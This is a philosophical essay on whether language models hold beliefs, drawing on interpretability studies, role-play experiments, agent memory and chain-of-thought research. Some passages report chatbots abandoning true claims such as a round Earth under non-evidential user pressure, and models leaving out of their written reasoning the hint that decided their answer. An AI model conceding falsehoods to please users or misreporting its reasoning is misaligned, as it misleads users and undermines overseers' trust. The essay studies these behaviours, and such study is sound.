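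With three hidden states, a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For one of the sources, the ideal observer's points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map, the simplest kind, from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities. The points it produced closely matched the fractal. A map fitted on a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which string, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

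Work by Shai and colleagues suggests that the activations represent more than the probabilities of the next symbol. Two different belief states can give the same probabilities. Suppose a source repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts watching partway through and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random one. After "10", it is equally likely that the next digit must be 0 and that it must be 1. The chance of a 0 is one half in both cases, but the observer should expect different things later on. Shai and colleagues trained a network on a more complex source with the same feature. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched differences in next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The match with belief states appeared only when they combined the activations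 from all the layers.

This shows that training a network to predict the next symbol can lead it to represent more than the next symbol. But the sources had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network used its representation to update.

A belief state can also have separate parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when a source has several independent hidden variables, networks represent a separate belief about each variable in its own set of directions. For the dog's three yes-or-no facts, the probabilities of all eight possibilities require seven numbers, since the eighth follows from the rest. If the facts are independent, three numbers are enough: one for the food, one for the door and one for the owner. A researcher could then change the number for the food without changing the others. This is close to propositional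 modularity, but it involves no sentences and works only for independent facts.

There is less evidence from models trained on ordinary language. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long series of random numbers that clustered around an average. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the true average and spread, and the corresponding activations lay along curved surfaces. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions soon followed, but they were more spread out for a few hundred tokens, as if the model were less sure. The researchers then tried to shift the model's expected average from 300 to 500 by changing its activations. Moving the activations in a straight line also made the predictions far too spread out, while following the curve mostly avoided this. If the model instead stored the average and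 the spread as separate sentences, the average could be changed without affecting the spread.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used an artificial source closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary prose while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions, moving to a neighbouring direction on a ring every twenty tokens or so. A small model was then trained only on the resulting text. A linear probe of the small model's activations identified the current direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer who knew everything about the process. The probe also matched the ideal observer's probabilities fairly well (R² = 0.49). However, it did nearly as well (R² = 0.41) on a comparison model whose training text had jumped between the directions at random. Most of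 the probe's success therefore came from clues in the recent words, and only a little came from the small model having learned how the hidden variable moves.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for similar shapes in the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B, whose training text had nothing planted in it. It found thirteen candidates, a few of which passed a stricter test, and describes this as preliminary evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes can read a model's beliefs about a user's flight preferences from its activations. But errors in the decoded beliefs did not predict errors in the model's choices, so it is still unclear whether those beliefs affect the choices at all.

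### A board without a single rulebook

The Othello network provides better evidence that a model uses its representations, because changing its representation of a square changed its moves. It learned to represent the board even though it was trained only on lists of moves, and Shai and colleagues point out that their theory would explain this. In a game with no hidden information, the position on the board determines which moves can follow, so an ideal predictor's belief state is the position.

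In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others examined the network's individual units and found that it updates its board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. A typical rule updates a few squares when someone has just played on a certain square and its neighbours are in a certain condition. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a general procedure, such as applying the rules of Othello much as a person would, but they thought it unlikely.

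This finding is compatible with the network representing the board, since Rosenschein's compiled circuits also tracked the world through many small operations. But it changes which errors we should expect. Someone who understands how tiles flip can apply the rule in any position, while a collection of local rules can fail in an unusual position that none of them covers well. A state can therefore look like a unified map in every position a researcher has tested but not work as one in others.

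### Giving up the round Earth

A belief state should also stay the same when no relevant evidence comes in. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested this with five claims that most people treat as beyond dispute, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. In each twenty-turn conversation, the user appealed to friendship, argued that the model could not really know anything, and used its earlier concessions against it, but never gave evidence about the claim. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement.

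All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. One accepted that the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were better at resisting appeals to friendship but more vulnerable to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then applied that reasoning to particular facts, and finally abandoned the claim.

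By Schwitzgebel's conditions, a model that gives up a claim without evidence against it falls short of believing\* it. But the study counted a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in just one of five runs, so it is weak evidence about how often models give in. Sokol and colleagues tested no people, and they accept that a model might only have been accommodating the user. They don't conclude that models lack core beliefs altogether. It would help to know what else changed when a model gave up a claim. A person who says that the Earth is flat to please a friend will still expect a flight from Sydney to Santiago to cross the Pacific. GPT-4o did go on to describe a flat world, with a sun that circles overhead like a lamp, but a novelist could write the same description without believing it.

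Consistent answers don't guarantee a stable state either. In twenty questions, a player is supposed to think of something and stick to it. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the game to separate two failures. A model might visibly contradict its earlier answers, or it might switch from, say, a penguin to an ostrich without any sign in the conversation, because every answer remained true of both.

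### Whose state is it?

Whether a model that accepts a flat Earth has changed its mind depends on what held the original belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers discusses this without first deciding whether language models have beliefs. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists would call this belief. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" only as a label, so someone who thinks real belief requires consciousness can use it too.

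Chalmers prefers to attribute quasi-beliefs to a *thread*, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the one before. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation. He prefers the thread to a single instance because a company can switch models partway through a conversation. He rejects the model itself, meaning the network with its fixed weights, because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of quasi-beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once.

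*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) holds that a change of model brings in a new mind. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word, and then guided the line. If a different model took over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan. It would have to build its own internal states from the transcript, and might end the line with "habit" instead. On a sentence-level account, the switch replaces any inner sentences the old model had formed. A dispositionalist might see no break if the new model behaved the same way.

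Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a *persona*, a stable character that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. They studied a conversation in which a model gradually came to present itself as a conscious being. They moved the stored activations for the model's earlier replies about 15 percent towards the assistant, leaving the text unchanged. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times after it. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona has a definite basis in the activations.

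One version of this view counts a new mind whenever the persona changes within a conversation. Its problem is that the new persona would start with access to everything the previous one had learned. Another version treats the same persona in every conversation as one mind. If one user told it that parliament was sitting and another told it that parliament was not, a single mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the mind would have many branches, and that beliefs in separate branches need not conflict any more than a person's beliefs at different times. They don't choose between these views and the virtual instance.

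Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Which reasoning came first would have made no difference if all instances of a model shared one belief about the case. In a further test, answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict decisions that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning as the decisions usually predicted them better.

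So the weights give a model's instances similar starting points, and each conversation can move its own instance away from them. Whether we attribute a belief to the model or to the instance may hardly matter when the belief is that Canberra is the capital, but it matters when the belief is about a patient whose case takes some thought. It also affects what counts as incoherence. If each conversation has its own believer, conflicting probabilities from different conversations are disagreements between believers, each of whom may be consistent. But then no single believer gave all sixteen answers about a patient, because each prompt began a new conversation. The number that predicts those answers would describe a tendency shared by sixteen short-lived believers, and the obvious explanation for it is that they have the same weights.

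## Can a model accept sentences without believing what they say?

After eight turns of pressure from a user, a chatbot may agree that the Earth is flat. It may have changed its mind, or it may only be going along with the user. A defence lawyer can think that her client is guilty and still argue in court from the premise that he is innocent. If models can do something similar, an investigator who finds a sentence that a model uses hasn't necessarily found something the model believes.

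### Balzac in Berdychiv

Dennett distinguished *opinions*, which are attitudes to sentences, from the kind of belief that animals share. His example came from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Dennett never forgot the sentence, and though he had no great confidence in it, he would have bet on it in a quiz. This attitude seemed to him quite unlike his beliefs about things he could see around him, which didn't seem to involve sentences at all. A dog believes that there is food in its bowl, but it has no opinions, because it has no sentences. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish 2024) quotes Dennett's remark that people with a language have to put its sentences "in boxes labeled 'True' and 'False'".

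These boxes resemble Fodor's belief box, but they contain sentences of a public language, and a person can put a sentence in the "True" box without understanding it well. For example, someone may read that quarks have half-integer spin and repeat this when a friend asks for a fact about quarks, despite hardly being able to explain it. Ronald de Sousa had already compared assent to a bet on the truth of a proposition, where the bet is all or nothing even if the confidence behind it varies.

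Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* develops these ideas into a two-level theory. *Basic beliefs* are dispositions that come in degrees and that people form without deciding to. *Superbeliefs* are commitments to use something as a premise in conscious reasoning, usually in words. For example, a woman who has decided to avoid monosodium glutamate reads that a brand of crackers contains it, concludes that she shouldn't eat them, and leaves them alone. Superbeliefs depend on basic beliefs, because to have a superbelief is to have the basic belief that one has made such a commitment. On this theory, the state-level account is right about the dog and about much of what people believe. Something close to the sentence-level account is right about the rest, although the sentences are in English and their exact wording can vary between occasions.

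The theory also gives Frankish a reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon. He agrees with them that everyday explanations assume separate beliefs, but he thinks only superbeliefs have to be separate. This reply works well for Clouseau if he thought the matter through in words, but it doesn't help with Alice if she walked to her office without thinking about why.

Critics doubt that the mind divides so neatly. *Mind and Supermind* contrasts belief that is conscious, all-or-nothing, active and often verbal with belief that is non-conscious, partial, passive and non-verbal. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sees little reason to think that these distinctions coincide. Someone who suddenly smells gas, for instance, has a conscious belief that is passive and needs no words. Clark, in *Belief, opinion and consciousness*, thinks that Dennett makes a crucial error in explaining what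 is special about human thought by adding what amounts to an extra top level.

### A lawyer at brunch

People also use premises that they don't believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, Cohen (1992) defines acceptance as a policy of including something among one's premises for deciding what to do or think. He asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. If a judge tells the jurors to disregard a confession, a juror may be unable to stop believing it, but she can leave it out of her reasoning. Cohen's pragmatic acceptance is different from accepting a sentence in Fodor's sense.

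Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that it can be reasonable to take something for granted in one context and not in another. People can also decline to rely on what they believe. In one of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes that a ladder is stable but doesn't take this for granted until she has checked it, because so much depends on it. Bratman distinguishes taking something for granted from merely supposing it and from pretending that it's true. The lawyer isn't pretending when she plans her whole case around her client's innocence.

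Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, sets out three differences on which the main writers on the subject largely agree:

- **Stability across contexts.** It would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. A lawyer can easily treat her client as innocent in the courtroom but not at brunch with her friends.
- **Response to evidence.** Beliefs normally change by themselves when people meet new evidence. The lawyer's premise rests on her professional duty, so it can survive evidence of her client's guilt.
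- **Voluntary control.** She can decide to adopt the premise, but she can't decide to believe it.

The first test is not enough on its own, because fragmented beliefs also vary with the situation. Lewis, for example, had conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street that he hadn't chosen.

Soter also proposes a mechanism, in which the lawyer still believes her client is guilty but prevents this belief from having its usual effects on her thoughts and actions, much as people control the effects of an emotion. If that is right, an investigator could look for the belief she is holding back. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found something like this in the language model they told to answer the opposite, since its activations still represented the facts correctly when its answers were wrong.

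### Gemini as a secret agent and as Qwen

Chatbots readily play roles, so it is often unclear whether a prompt has given a model a belief or a role. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss two cases involving Google's Gemini models and use an interpretationist standard of belief.

In the first case, the prompt described the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asked whether they were secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as the agent, but it first described snapping to attention, as a novelist might. After prompts of this kind, the researchers told models that they could stop role-playing and asked them about themselves. The models almost always stopped playing the role. Gemini 2.5 Pro also often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written such a prompt. So it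 probably didn't believe that it was guarding documents.

In the second case, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to stop acting as Qwen, though convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Prompts to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to be less plausible characters, didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen seems to have changed what it believed about itself.

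The three tests mostly support this reading. Gemini dropped the secret agent persona on request, much as the lawyer drops her premise at brunch, but it gave up the Qwen identity mainly in response to evidence. A model also has few other clues about which company made it, so believing the prompt would be reasonable. But Gemini may instead have treated "You are Qwen" as a standing instruction about what to call itself, since companies often build products on other companies' models and rename them. An instruction to pretend is easier to read as a game that the user can end.

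Smith and colleagues also conclude that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. But if each conversation has its own believer, a Gemini that believes it is Qwen in only one conversation isn't unstable. The first test then applies only within a conversation. The chatbots that gave up the claim that the Earth is round do badly on that test. They also do badly on the second, because nobody had given them evidence against the claim.

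Voluntary control is the hardest test to apply. The lawyer has her own reasons for adopting her premise, whereas a model usually adopts one because it was prompted to. A more practical test is whether the model drops the premise once the reason for using it no longer applies. By that test, Gemini at most pragmatically accepted that it was a secret agent.

It is unclear whether Gemini regarded the scene as fiction before anyone asked. A dispositionalist can say that its readiness to stop playing the role already counted as treating the scene as fiction. A sentence-level theorist needs to know whether Gemini had already accepted a sentence such as "This scene is fiction" or only formed one when asked.

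We can compare what the lawyer argues in court with what she does elsewhere. She might, for example, refuse to leave her handbag with her client. Smith and colleagues point out that in a purely conversational setting there is little difference between what a model does and what it says. We therefore have little other behavior to compare with the model's statements.

### A player with one desire

Frankish suggests that conversation is a game for language models. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv. It also answered that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that someone who wanted to see where Balzac was married should go there. According to Frankish, nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. He deliberately uses a theory of belief that is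 generous to models and close to Dennett's. On this theory, he concludes that the model had this belief and millions of others.

Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to language models than beliefs. On Dennett's approach, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. A language model has no needs that it could meet by informing or advising anyone, so Frankish attributes to it a single desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*. The player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear by the standards of human conversation. Instructions can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction instead of truth. When ChatGPT produces "Berdychiv", it is making a move in this game, not asserting anything. It produces the word because it believes that this is a good move, and it believes that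 partly because it believes Balzac was married there.

Unlike the lawyer, the model does believe its premise, and its case is closer to Dennett's opinions. Frankish allows that we could equally describe the model as believing that the *sentence* "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is useful for making truthful moves, and he suspects that the two descriptions would predict the same behaviour. Such an opinion affects only what the model writes, whereas people also use their opinions to decide what to eat and where to go. This relies on more basic abilities that people share with animals, and Frankish compares the model, which lacks them, to a penthouse without the lower floors.

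The claim about desires is the weaker half of the account. Frankish says we shouldn't treat people as mere players of the chat game because they do many other things, many of which are systematically related to what they say. The same reason now applies to many AI systems. An agent that books flights, edits files and sends email does things we can't predict just by knowing that it wants to produce good replies. To predict that it will look for another flight when the first is full, we have to suppose that it is trying to get someone to Canberra. Frankish could reply that its only desire is to play a longer game. But if the game includes booking real flights, it isn't clear how wanting to play it differs from wanting to book them.

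### Otto's notebook and an agent's memory file

Language agents keep their memories as sentences in a file. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put twenty-five of these agents in a simulated town and gave one the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at a café. She invited others, who recorded the invitation in their memories, and some of them passed it on. Five agents came to the party at the right time. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the sentences in an agent's memory play the role of beliefs. The agent records what it observes as sentences in the file, combines these with goals, also written in English, to form a plan, and then acts on the plan.

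It may not matter that a file is outside the network. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They point out that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary for belief.

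An agent's file may meet the first two conditions but fail the others. Some agents search a large memory and miss the entry they need. Others copy text from a web page into the file without checking it. We can test whether an agent trusts its file by changing an entry. If the file lists a client's next meeting in Sydney, the agent should book a flight there, and if someone changes the entry to Canberra, the agent should book a flight to Canberra instead. Unlike with ROME, we know where the item is and what it means. If the agent does this, the entry has its own effect on behaviour, as propositional modularity requires.

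The network has no other information about the client's meeting, so nothing contradicts the file, and the same is true for Otto. The case is harder if the file contains the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the network would otherwise answer "Canberra". If an agent ignores the sentence, it hasn't accepted it. If it books a flight to Sydney for someone who wants to see the national parliament, but says when challenged that the capital is Canberra, it is using the sentence much as the lawyer uses a premise. If it uses the sentence everywhere, defends it and corrects people who disagree, it is hard to deny that the agent believes it.

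Experiments on prompts suggest that any of these could happen, and they are relevant because an agent reads its file as part of its context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues persuaded a model with a prompt, but it tended to back down when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger trained their model to treat facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. Their training changed how the network treated a sentence in the prompt without changing the kind of sentence it was, so reading an agent's file isn't enough to tell what the agent believes.

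Acting on even a simple entry also takes a lot of information that the file doesn't contain. To book the flight, the agent has to understand English, know that Canberra has an airport and realise that the client must arrive before the meeting starts. This fits the two-level theory in *Mind and Supermind* better than it fits a pure sentence-level account. The file provides explicit premises, and the network's dispositions enable the agent to act on them. So the agent has part of the lower level that Frankish thought was missing, although it still has no biological needs.

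### Premises on the page

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If each line serves as a premise for the next, the text looks like a series of accepted sentences that anyone can read. We can test whether a line serves as a premise by using Stich's method of covering a sentence on the inner screen and seeing whether the conclusion still appears.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues similarly cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. A more recent experiment by Smolin and Wilder also suggests that the written reasoning matters, because the model's probabilities varied with it.

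A model's written reasoning can also leave out a premise that affects its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a model can give one argument when something else determined its answer.

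In such a case, the model might still defend the written argument. The hint had an effect like that of Clouseau's belief about the train, but the text gave other grounds for the answer. An investigator who read only the text would be wrong about why the model gave its answer, and might also think it relied on premises that had no effect. Covering a line can reveal that a written premise had no effect, but it can't reveal a premise that the model never wrote down. To find unwritten premises, researchers have to change the question, as Chen and colleagues did, or look at the activations.
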